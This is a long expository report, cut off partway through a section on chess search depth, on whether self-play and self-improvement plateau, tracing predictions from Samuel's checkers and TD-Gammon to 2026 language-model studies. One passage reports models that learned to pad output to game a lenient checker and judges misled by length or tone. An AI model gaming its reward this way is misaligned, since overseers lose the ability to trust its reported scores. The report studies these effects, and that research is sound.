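# Predictions that self-play and self-improvement would plateau, checked against the record

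## What a plateau is and how to score a prediction of one

Most machine-learning programs learn from material that people supply, such as records of expert games, labelled photographs or written text. Some instead learn from material they generate themselves. For example, a game program plays many thousands of games against a copy of itself, or a language model (a program that learns to continue text) writes practice problems and trains on its own answers. This approach is appealing because the supply never runs out and its quality isn't limited to the human level. Since the 1950s, researchers have raised versions of the same objection, that a program can't learn anything new from itself and so must soon stop improving.

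The objection is still current. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) states that "current self-improvement consistently saturates". It cites Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, which stops gaining after a few rounds. It also cites work in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often made it worse, and notes that even programs that rewrite their own code depend on external tests to make progress. The word "saaturates" therefore covers rather different findings, including a method that stops improving and a lack of outside feedback. To check such a claim against events, we need to know which method is supposed to stop improving and what counts as stopping.

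### Learning from one's own output

A self-improvement loop is any procedure that trains a system's next version on the system's own outputs. Self-play is the oldest kind, in which a program gets its experience by playing against itself or copies of itself. The usual first example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. In R-Zero, a recent example, one copy of a language model generates problems for another copy to solve.

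Self-distillation means training a model on the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), a frozen copy of a model reads the reference solutions to problems it had failed and writes out its own working for each. The model is then trained on the working that proves correct. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model produced. The Bonito method, for example, turns textbook passages into question-and-answer pairs and trains a model on the pairs.

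Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, distinguishes between the feedback a learner gets and an observer's judgement of whether it has really improved. The feedback comes from something inside the loop, such as a score, a reward or a critic. The observer is outside the loop, and their judgement never reaches the learner. The feedback and the external measure can therefore diverge, and a flaw in either can make a curve go flat.

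### Diminishing returns, plateaus and ceilings

People who say a method "levels off" may mean any of three things. The numbers below are invented. They measure skill in points on an open-ended scale, against units of effort.

| Effort | Logarithmic | Stalled, then resumed | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| 100 | 50 | 31 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 31 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 55 | 60 |

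*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of effort brings less improvement than the last, though improvement may never stop. The logarithmic column (10 plus 20 times the base-10 logarithm of effort) gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in effort, without limit. On a plot against hours, it looks flat after the first hundred, but it is still rising. Real improvement can slow faster than this. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), three OpenAI models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems with feedback on their earlier tries. On the AIME 25 competition problems, they gained 16.7% on average in the first 20 rounds and 2.2% in the next 30. A logarithmic curve with the same gain in the first 20 rounds would have gained about 5% in the next 30. The models' improvement had slowed more than that, but it had not quite stopped.

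A *plateau* is a stretch of training or development in which more effort brings no measurable improvement. A plateau applies to a particular method, and progress may resume when the method changes. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several self-improvement methods eleven physics textbooks to learn from, then tested them on problems that Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, could not reliably solve. One method, ACE, distils worked exercises into a list of tips for the model to consult. It raised accuracy on textbook problems from about 29% to about 40% in 8.5 hours of processor time, but accuracy then stayed between 38% and 41% for the remaining 54 hours. Running longer didn't help the other four methods they timed either, including R-Zero, which ran for 614 hours. They concluded that progress needs "a different self-evolution loop, not a longer one".

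Chen and colleagues blame the methods rather than the model because the same model could solve much harder olympiad problems when given hints assembled from the same textbooks. It solved all 90 within eight attempts, while the best training method got it to 7%. The perfect score partly reflects selection, since they had kept only problems on which the hints worked. With hints written by a different model, it solved 56 of 90, or about 62%. That is still far above 7%, so it is hard to argue that the model had reached its limit.

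A *ceiling* is a level that a given method cannot pass however much effort goes into it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, and fitted this curve to the results:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power spent so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The S-shaped column above is this formula with R₀ = 10, A = 60, C_mid = 30 and B = 1. The formula has separate parameters for speed and ceiling. In the paper's experiments, many popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mainly changed the speed, while doing the arithmetic of the model's final layer at higher precision raised the fitted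 ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

A fitted ceiling is an extrapolation, but it can be tested. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. So a ceiling can be real for one recipe and still move when someone changes how the recipe rounds its numbers. Ceilings are also hard to predict early. Between 10 and 100 units of effort, the logarithmic and S-shaped columns both rise by twenty-odd points, so a forecaster at that stage has little evidence for telling them apart.

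The claim that *no* method can pass a certain ceiling is much larger, and establishing it takes knowledge of the task itself or a proof, not just a flat curve. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed changes may refer to the procedure that checks them, no check that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. This result limits what a check can guarantee, not how good the system can become. A check can still provide that guarantee if the tests have a time limit and the list of candidate changes is finite.

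Psychologists had a similar argument about human skill. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a review of that debate, distinguishes plateaus from asymptotes, which are levels that performance approaches and never passes. According to the review, the distinction matters because the two are overcome by different means, and some apparent limits are "spurious".

### The five limits

When a curve goes flat, the cause is one or more of five things: the task, the check, exploration, the learner and the measure. Schaul's conditions for continued improvement cover three of them: the learner needs informative feedback that matches the observer's aim (the check), broad enough coverage of situations (exploration), and enough capacity (the learner). A curve can also go flat because the task has nothing left to teach, or because the measure doesn't register further learning.

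A program that reaches perfect play plateaus because the task leaves no room to improve. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by self-play at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. On boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the best networks grew stronger with compute until they matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards that small. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and confirmed with a game solver that the plateau was at perfect play. Further improvement requires a harder task, such as a larger board. In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

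Jones's data also show that the learner can be the limit. Each network plateaued at its own level, and the long steady rise appears only if one takes the best network at each level of compute. Anyone watching only a small network would have seen self-play stop producing gains while larger networks kept improving. A bigger or better-designed learner removes this limit, and the precision fix by Khatri and colleagues is an example of such a design improvement.

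The check fails when the feedback is wrong or absent. Wrong feedback leads to reward hacking, in which the learner scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The discrepancy between the training score and the true score usually can't be measured, because the true score is unknown. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models against deliberately weakened checkers in a setting where they could compute the discrepancy exactly. With one lenient checker, the models learned to pad their output. The checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Someone who saw only the checker's score would have reported excellent progress. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the figures come from only 96 test episodes.

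Language models that act as judges have similar weak spots. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in 36% of them, and in 75% when given an explicit list of criteria. This limit is removed by an external check, meaning a source of correct feedback outside the learner, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a program's tests. The check has to be sound, because models also exploit flaws in automatic verification (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2026).

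Exploration limits progress when the learner meets only a narrow range of situations. Good feedback alone does not fix this because, as Schaul observes, a judge may always rank the better move higher and the learner may still never try it. Yu and colleagues asked models to invent 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds of query each set contained. On their own, GPT-5.5 produced about 11 and DeepSeek-V4 about 12, while prompting with a varied set of human-made examples produced 29. New sources of variety, such as random starting positions, different opponents or problems from outside, remove the limit.

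It is often hard to tell whether a plateau comes from faulty checking of answers or from poor exploration. Yu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, trained on answers it had labelled itself, raised its average score from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds added little or did harm. They attribute this to accumulated errors in the labels. They also say that such loops drift towards problems the model has already mastered, which would explain the flat scores equally well. To separate the two explanations, someone has to supply correct labels or fresh problems and see which makes the score rise again.

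Scores can also plateau because of the test itself. If every strong model scores 97%, the test can't show which is best, or whether next year's is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 standard tests of language models and found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. The paper uses "stagnation" only for tests where the leading scores are close together but still far from the maximum. Its index can't fully distinguish these tests from ones where the leaders are near the maximum, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum. Harder questions, more questions or a different scale make it possible to tell the models apart again.

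### Elo ratings

Games have a scale with no built-in top. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts the result. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For D = 200, the power is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316 = 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games.

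An Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, a lead of 800 gives 0.99, and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. Going from 800 to 1,200 therefore adds less than one point per hundred games, though it is as large an Elo gain as going from 400 to 800. If a program's Elo rises in a straight line, a chart of its win rate against a fixed opponent will still show a plateau.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength. A player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and a tenfold increase in strength is worth 400 Elo points. Jones's Hex networks gained about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so their strength grew about eighteenfold each time. The same networks therefore show diminishing returns in Elo per hour but increasing returns in strength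 per hour, and a prediction of "diminishing returns" that doesn't specify a scale is compatible with both.

Elo has weaknesses too. Ratings are relative, so adding 100 points to everybody's changes nothing. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings are meaningless. If a program has only played related programs, its rating may also be a poor guide to how well it would do against other opponents.

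### Scoring a prediction

Scoring a prediction of a plateau requires knowing who made it, when, which method and measure it covers, and what conditions it states. The prediction then gets one of four verdicts. It *held* if progress stopped as predicted on the stated measure. It *failed* if the method it named went past the predicted stopping point. It *held only under its stated conditions* if the stall appeared where those conditions applied and disappeared when somebody lifted them. It is *undecided* if nobody has run the relevant test, or if the wording fits either outcome.

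The evidence that would refute a plateau prediction depends on what the prediction claims. Continued progress does not refute a prediction of diminishing returns. If a new method surpasses an old one's plateau, the prediction about the old method still stands, though people often cite such results as refutations. A claimed ceiling on all methods is refuted as soon as any method passes it, but can almost never be confirmed except in a solved game or by a proof.

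Old forecasts seldom include the details needed to score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too imprecise to judge, or the information needed to check them was hard to find. Few gave a degree of confidence, and most had no baseline for comparison. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, addressed the same difficulty by classifying predictions by type before judging them, and tried this on five well-known cases. Judges can still disagree about how accurate forecasters have been overall. According to the forum post *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the writer Dan Luu rated the accuracy of futurists as quite bad overall, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder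 Open Philanthropy, and the research firm Arb assessed it more favorably.

A later reader can interpret a vague prediction in whichever way suits their argument, so it is safer to score it as undecided. Forgotten predictions are harder to correct for. A researcher who expected a plateau, got one and dropped the project probably published nothing, while a confident prediction that a famous program proved wrong gets quoted for decades. The surviving predictions therefore probably include too many spectacular failures, and the share of them that failed can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail in general.

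## Backgammon: the argument that self-play needs dice

By the late 1990s, a program had taught itself backgammon to roughly the level of the best human players, while attempts to do the same in chess and Go had gone much worse. Several researchers suspected that the difference was due to dice, which backgammon has and the other two games don't. This version of the old objection to self-play is easier to check than a bare forecast that learning will stop, because it includes a specific cause.

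### Samuel's checkers program

The oldest evidence comes from checkers (draughts), which has no dice. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of terms, such as how freely each side could move. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, plus a fixed term for being ahead in pieces. It learned by changing the weights and swapping terms in and out.

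Samuel first had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the two differed, the earlier score was probably wrong, and Alpha shifted its weights to reduce the gap. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, then copied Alpha's if Alpha won. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero.

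Samuel pictured learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. On a lesser peak, every small change makes play worse, so a learner that makes only small changes stays there. The drastic step of removing the largest weight forces it to start climbing from somewhere else. Samuel could also restore earlier settings by hand.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic, with at least 20 different terms holding the largest weight at some point. Samuel slowed the changes down, and in the next series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a programming error stopped Beta from updating for part of the second series. By then people were describing the program as a better-than-average player, and Samuel thought the tests had reached "the stage of diminishing returns".

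Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that this kind of learning "soon approached a plateau", and he blamed the hand-written list of terms. No choice of weights can make up for a list that leaves out what matters in a position. He had replaced the weighted sum with a richer scoring scheme, but that disappointed too. According to his draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), even players below master strength found its weaknesses and steered games towards them.

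Samuel thought the limit was in the learner. Tesauro, who wrote the backgammon program, later cited the same checkers work as a case of self-play going wrong in a game without chance, which would mean the limit was exploration. We can't tell from Samuel's experiments which explanation is right, because he changed several things at once. He had also added some variety himself by making Beta begin with each of the seven possible first moves in turn.

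### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. A player can hit a lone enemy piece and send it back to the far end, or build a blockade. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking even a few turns ahead means considering an enormous number of positions. A 1990s program therefore couldn't rely on search to play well, as chess programs did, and had to evaluate positions accurately.

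Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already written Neurogammon, which learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he replaced the expert games with self-play. The learner was a neural network that took in 198 numbers describing where the pieces stood, with no hint about which arrangements were good. A layer of up to 40 hidden units processed these numbers, each unit computing a weighted sum and passing it through an S-shaped curve. The network then estimated each side's chances of winning and of winning a gammon, which counts double.

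To choose a move, the program listed every legal move for the roll, ran the network on each resulting position and picked the one with the best expected result for the side to move. The same network played both sides. After each step it changed its weights by the *temporal-difference* rule:

w_(t+1) − w_t = α (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k, summed over k = 1 to t

Here w stands for the weights, Y_t for one of the network's estimates at step t, and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes. The gradient ∇Y_k measures how much the estimate at step k would change if each weight changed slightly. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

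Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.60, and one step later at 0.70. The difference is 0.10, so the rule changes the weights to raise the earlier estimate. It also raises the estimate before that, with the change scaled by 0.7, and the one before that, scaled by 0.49. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate, Y_(t+1). That result is the only outside feedback in the procedure, because every earlier correction moves one of the network's estimates towards its next estimate.

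There was good reason to expect self-play to fail. No convergence proof covered a network with hidden units that also chose the moves it learned from, and Tesauro thought it might get stuck in strategies that were "self-consistent but non-optimal". The network also started with random weights, so its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Tesauro trained a network on the whole game only as a baseline for methods that seemed more sensible.

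### How well it played

Before training, the network won about 1% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. After self-play, the best network won 66.2%. Tesauro estimated that a human beginner would win 40% and an expert 75%. He also trained networks of the same design on more than 15,000 positions, each labeled with a human expert's choice of move. The best of those won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and 45% of 10,000 games against the best self-taught network. The self-taught network also tied with Neurogammon, which had the benefit of hand-designed descriptions of the board.

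Training took from 50,000 games for the smallest networks to 200,000 for the largest. Tesauro couldn't tell whether performance after that was flat or still rising very slowly. Larger networks did better, as they later would in Jones's Hex experiments, so performance was at least partly limited by network size.

The program that played the champions used human knowledge of backgammon as well as self-play. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that version 1.0 and its successors added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input. Version 2.0 had much more training and looked two moves ahead.

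| Version | Games against top humans | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, so the last row doesn't establish that the two sides were equal. Expert analysis of the moves is better evidence. Bill Robertie, the former world champion who played version 2.1, judged it to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, checked dozens of the program's games by having a computer play out the difficult positions thousands of times, and concluded that the program's judgement of positions was better than his.

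TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For some 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a bold move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it with success, and slotting almost disappeared from tournaments. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a program can't learn anything new from itself.

### What the dice do

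In 1992 Tesauro considered the dice a handicap. They make the result of a game noisy, which he presumed would make learning harder than in checkers. Three years later he partly credited the dice for the program's success, and gave three reasons.

One argument that self-play needs dice is that they force exploration, by pushing the game into positions that neither side would have chosen. In a *deterministic* game (one without chance), a program that always plays the move it rates highest may keep playing the same few lines. Tesauro warned that it "might develop some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" within that narrow range.

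Dice also help ensure that games end. Backgammon pieces move only forward unless an opponent hits them, so even two random players eventually reach a result. In some deterministic games, two bad players could shuffle their pieces back and forth forever, and the network would never receive a final result to learn from.

The remaining reason is that dice make a position's value a smoother function of the position, and networks fit smooth functions more easily than jagged ones. With dice, the value is a probability, and a small change in the position usually changes it only slightly. In chess, every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, and moving a single pawn can turn one into another.

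Tesauro also pointed to an advantage of backgammon that has little to do with dice. Simple rules such as "lone pieces are bad" are enough to beat a typical human beginner. The network learned these in its first few thousand games and built on them. He guessed that equally simple rules would be worth much less in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

Tesauro thought that self-play in a deterministic game would need another source of noise, but he didn't claim that it couldn't work without dice. He suggested starting each training game from a random position or adding some randomness to the program's choice of moves. He noted that added noise had already proved important in self-play experiments with Othello and Go.

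### Learning without the learning algorithm

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that Tesauro's algorithm had received too much of the credit, and the game of backgammon too little. They tested this by removing the algorithm. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and it learned by *hill-climbing*:

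1. Make a challenger by adding small random changes to the champion's weights.
2. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, using the same dice for both games and swapping sides, so that some of the luck cancels out.
3. If the challenger wins enough games (at first, three out of four), move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

An earlier version, in which a winning challenger replaced the champion, improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity". With so few games per match, a worse player could win by luck. Moving the champion only 5% of the way toward a winning challenger limited the effect of such wins. Pollack and Blair also raised the number of wins required during training, first to five out of six and later to seven out of eight.

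After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best player overall won about 45%. These scores are modest, but the learning method was about as weak as possible and started from scratch.

When Pollack and Blair trained ten more players on the same schedule, only one became competitive. The other nine had faced the stricter tests too early, before challengers were succeeding often enough. Pollack and Blair then made the test stricter only after more than 15% of challengers were winning, and all ten players became competitive. The game and its dice were the same in both sets of runs, so the nine players had failed because of when the tests became stricter.

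In another experiment, Pollack and Blair trained players against fixed opponents taken from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the first run. Against the weakest opponent, learning was fast and then tapered off. Against the strongest, it was slow at first because the learner hardly ever won. A player trained against itself did better than all of these. Pollack and Blair argue that this is because self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength, which keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

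They also tried to measure what was special about backgammon. They took positions from their final network's games against itself and estimated each side's chance of winning by playing every position out with 200 different dice sequences. As long as the two sides could still hit or block each other, each side's chance typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. They called this *reversibility*. Because either side could still win, nearly every move could affect the result and teach the network something. In Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead tends to grow.

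Pollack and Blair had gone further in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier version of the paper. They argued that the dice alone could not explain TD-Gammon's success, because others had added randomness to deterministic games, generally without success. This view is more pessimistic than Tesauro's, since it implies that his remedy would often fail.

### Mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair describe learning as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose the student's weaknesses, and a student, who benefits when they stay hidden. In self-play one program has both roles, and the two can settle into an arrangement that suits both, such as steering every game towards a draw or taking turns losing on purpose. Pollack and Blair call this a *mediocre stable state*. In this equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and learning stops even though the play is poor.

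Tic-tac-toe shows how this can happen. Suppose a program keeps a table with a value for each position, where 1 means a win for X, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. With the squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row, the program now plays the same game each time it plays itself. X starts on 5, O replies on 1, and the remaining moves are 9, 3, 2, 8, 4, 6 and 7, which ends in a draw. The table gives every position in this game a value of 0, and it rates every other move as slightly worse for the player who makes it.

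The program will now play the same game again. Every estimate and the final result are 0, so every difference in the temporal-difference rule is also 0 and no value changes, however many more games the program plays.

Now a stranger playing O answers the opening move with square 2 instead of 1, a mistake that lets X force a win. X takes 1, which threatens 9, and O has to block. X then takes 4, which threatens both 6 and 7. But the program has never seen these positions and may well miss the win. If it had chosen a random move one time in ten during training, O would sometimes have played 2, X would sometimes have found the win by chance, and the values would have started to change.

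The problem can't be detected from the program's self-play results alone, because two perfect players also draw every game of tic-tac-toe. A long run of draws could mean that the program has mastered the game or that it has learned only one line of play, and only games against an outside opponent can show which.

According to Pollack and Blair, backgammon prevents such arrangements. It has no draws, the dice keep the players from narrowing the game, and a few bad early moves don't usually hand the opponent an easy win, so it is hard to lose on purpose. This is plausible, but they ran their experiments only on backgammon and did not show the same method failing on other games. They also mention a theoretical objection. The computer scientist Michael Littman had shown that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, appropriate self-play converges to the best play for both sides. His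 result doesn't cover a player who never tries the alternatives, like the one in the example.

### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair believed that their players were about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that temporal-difference learning had not been essential. They had no direct comparison, because Tesauro had never tested those networks against Pubeval. He ran that test in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998). His network with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of 10,000 games, and his network with 40 won 60.2%.

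By Tesauro's conversion, the gap between 40–45% and 56% equals 400 to 550 points on the tournament rating scale. That is about the difference between an average human player and a world-class one.

Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function, in which each feature of the board counts for the same amount whatever else is on the board. Pubeval is built from two linear functions, so a network that had learned anything beyond a linear function should have been able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player won 41%, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. Small weights keep the hidden units on the nearly straight middle part of their S-shaped curves, so the whole network behaves like a linear function. Tesauro called his explanation a working hypothesis, and left open whether hill-climbing would have got further with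 much more training.

Tesauro's reply undermines Pollack and Blair's claim about the algorithm more than their claim about the game. A very weak method got a long way in backgammon through self-play, but it stopped at about the stage that he says temporal-difference learning passes through early. The two methods reached different plateaus in the same game with the same dice, so the dice can't have set either level.

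### Early attempts at Go and chess

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried Tesauro's approach on Go, a deterministic game, using a small 9×9 board. To add the noise that Tesauro would recommend, they had their program choose moves at random, with better-rated moves more likely. A plain network needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public program.

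They then redesigned the network to apply the same pattern detectors all over the board and to predict which player would own each point at the end, instead of just the final score. Through self-play, the new network also became slightly better than Wally, but after only 3,000 games. Both networks learned from randomised self-play, so most of the slowness had come from the first network's design.

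A network trained against Wally, however, soon pulled ahead of the self-taught one. After about 2,000 games, it had adapted so closely to Wally that it was getting worse against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. Evidently, a fixed opponent can narrow a learner's experience too. The researchers then switched the network's training to Many Faces, and after another 1,000 games it could reliably beat that program when it was set to a low playing level.

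In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, Thrun trained a program called NeuroChess on a mix of self-play and grandmaster games. It won about 13% of its games against the public program GNU-Chess when both used the same search. Its openings were terrible, and it often moved its queen to the centre in the first few moves. Thrun traced this habit to the human games. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so a central queen correlated with winning, and the network wrongly learned that the move was good in itself. More self-play removed the habit but made training far slower.

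Thrun doubted that an approach like this would ever learn to open a chess game well. His reasons, none of which involved dice, were that training time was limited, the board description left out information, and a large network took about a hundred times as long as a simple formula to evaluate a position.

The best result in chess came from avoiding self-play. In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) adapted Tesauro's method to KnightCap, a program that searches ahead. They had it play people and programs on the internet to avoid the "premature convergence" they associated with self-play. KnightCap started out knowing only the values of the pieces, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games over three days. They considered online opponents the main reason for this success.

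KnightCap then plateaued, mainly because it kept repeating the same weak openings. After its designers gave it a way to learn openings, it reached a rating of 2400–2500 on a different chess server. So a program with plenty of varied opponents could also get stuck in a narrow set of games.

There was some evidence on the other side. Baxter and colleagues mention an experiment by Beal and Smith (1997) that used self-play with some random moves to learn the values of the chess pieces. After about 2,000 games, the learned values were at least as good as the traditional 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. Piece values are a tiny part of chess, but the result is what one would expect from Tesauro's account when noise is added to a deterministic game.

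### The prediction around 2000

In 2000, Baxter and colleagues wrote of "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated TD-Gammon's success in Othello, Go or chess. They listed the usual explanations for why backgammon was different: programs can play hundreds of thousands of training games quickly, the value of a position changes smoothly, and the dice force some exploration. They added that shallow search is good enough against human backgammon players, whereas judging a chess position reliably seems to require looking many moves ahead.

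This work led to two versions of the prediction, and different evidence would refute each. Tesauro predicted that self-play in a deterministic game will tend to get stuck in a narrow range of positions unless something adds variety. A program that succeeds with random openings or randomised moves is consistent with this prediction. Only a program that becomes strong while always playing its preferred move from the same starting position would count against it.

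Pollack and Blair's version is that the game itself has to keep both sides in contention and rule out easy draws, and that added randomness is not enough. They offered this as a hypothesis about why self-play had worked in backgammon, and didn't say how strong a self-taught chess program could become before it got stuck. A strong self-taught player of chess or Go would be a serious counterexample even if its training included noise, so AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero matter more to this version than to Tesauro's.

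Thrun and Baxter and colleagues described different obstacles: slow networks, too little training time and the difficulty of combining a network with deep search. These were limits of the learning programs and computers of the 1990s, and they would have held back a chess program no matter how varied its games were.

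## Chess engines: diminishing returns and the limit set by draws

The strongest chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on search and did not teach themselves to play. A program tried its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on to a set depth. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a hand-written formula, then chose the move that led to the best score it could force. Programmers count depth in *plies*, a ply being one move by one player. Faster computers could search more plies in the same time, and most people in the field expected each extra ply to be worth less than the one before.

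To test this, programmers measured what an extra ply was worth by having a program play a copy of itself that searched one ply less. They called this "self-play", but neither copy learned from the games, so "handicap match" is a clearer name.

### What one more ply is worth

Ken Thompson ran the first such matches with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Heinz (2000) recounts the surprising result in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. Between 3 and 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points, with no sign of a decline. A second Belle experiment in 1983, which went up to 9 plies, found a gain of 217 points per ply.

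A constant gain per ply means diminishing returns on computing time. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, but programs can skip many of them, because once they find one reply that refutes a move, they don't need to look for others. With this shortcut alone, each ply takes about six times as much work as the last, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. At that rate, Belle's 246 points per ply come to about 95 points for each doubling of computing power. This is the logarithmic pattern described at the start of the report. Belle's results don't support the sceptics, who expected something worse than logarithmic.

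Other programs behaved much like Belle. Hitech gained 195 points per ply, a version of it with less chess knowledge gained 232, and Phoenix gained 228. The Turk gained about 200, and its deeper versions did slightly better from 6 plies onwards. Zugzwang, which was tested at different speeds instead of different depths, gained 109 points per doubling of speed over nine doublings.

*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that the benefit of searching deeper does decline in chess, but that the programs' mistakes hid the decline. Handicap matches had shown it clearly in Othello and checkers. Chess programs searching up to 9 plies, the paper argued, still made so many mistakes that a slightly deeper search could always exploit plenty of them. Heinz doubted that this evidence would pass a proper statistical test.

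Two teams disagreed about how far search could go. In 1990 Hans Berliner's team, which had built Hitech, wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not "in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Feng-hsiung Hsu's team projected that its machine, Deep Thought, would reach a rating of 3400 with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Regan estimates from the quality of its moves that it played that match at about 2850, give or take 190, which is between the two forecasts. The win does not clearly refute Berliner's prediction, because Deep Blue's designers had improved its evaluation of positions as well as its speed.

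*Limitations of brute-force programs* (jim, 1981), a newsgroup post by the programmer who wrote TECH, put that program's theoretical limit at about 13 plies. Reaching it would take some 400,000 processors working in parallel, and with any more, the speed of light would start to matter. The prediction has held up fairly well for programs that examine every move. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading free chess engine, says that plain search reaches a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 even at millions of positions per second. Modern engines search far beyond 13 plies by ignoring most moves. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply.

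### Heinz's experiment

The early handicap matches were too short to settle whether returns diminish with depth. Thompson's had 20 games each. If the deeper side scored 15 points out of 20, or 75%, the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s over n games, would be 0.097. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 56% to 94%, which means the extra ply could be worth from 42 to 478 Elo points. A fall from 250 points per ply to 150 would be too small to detect.

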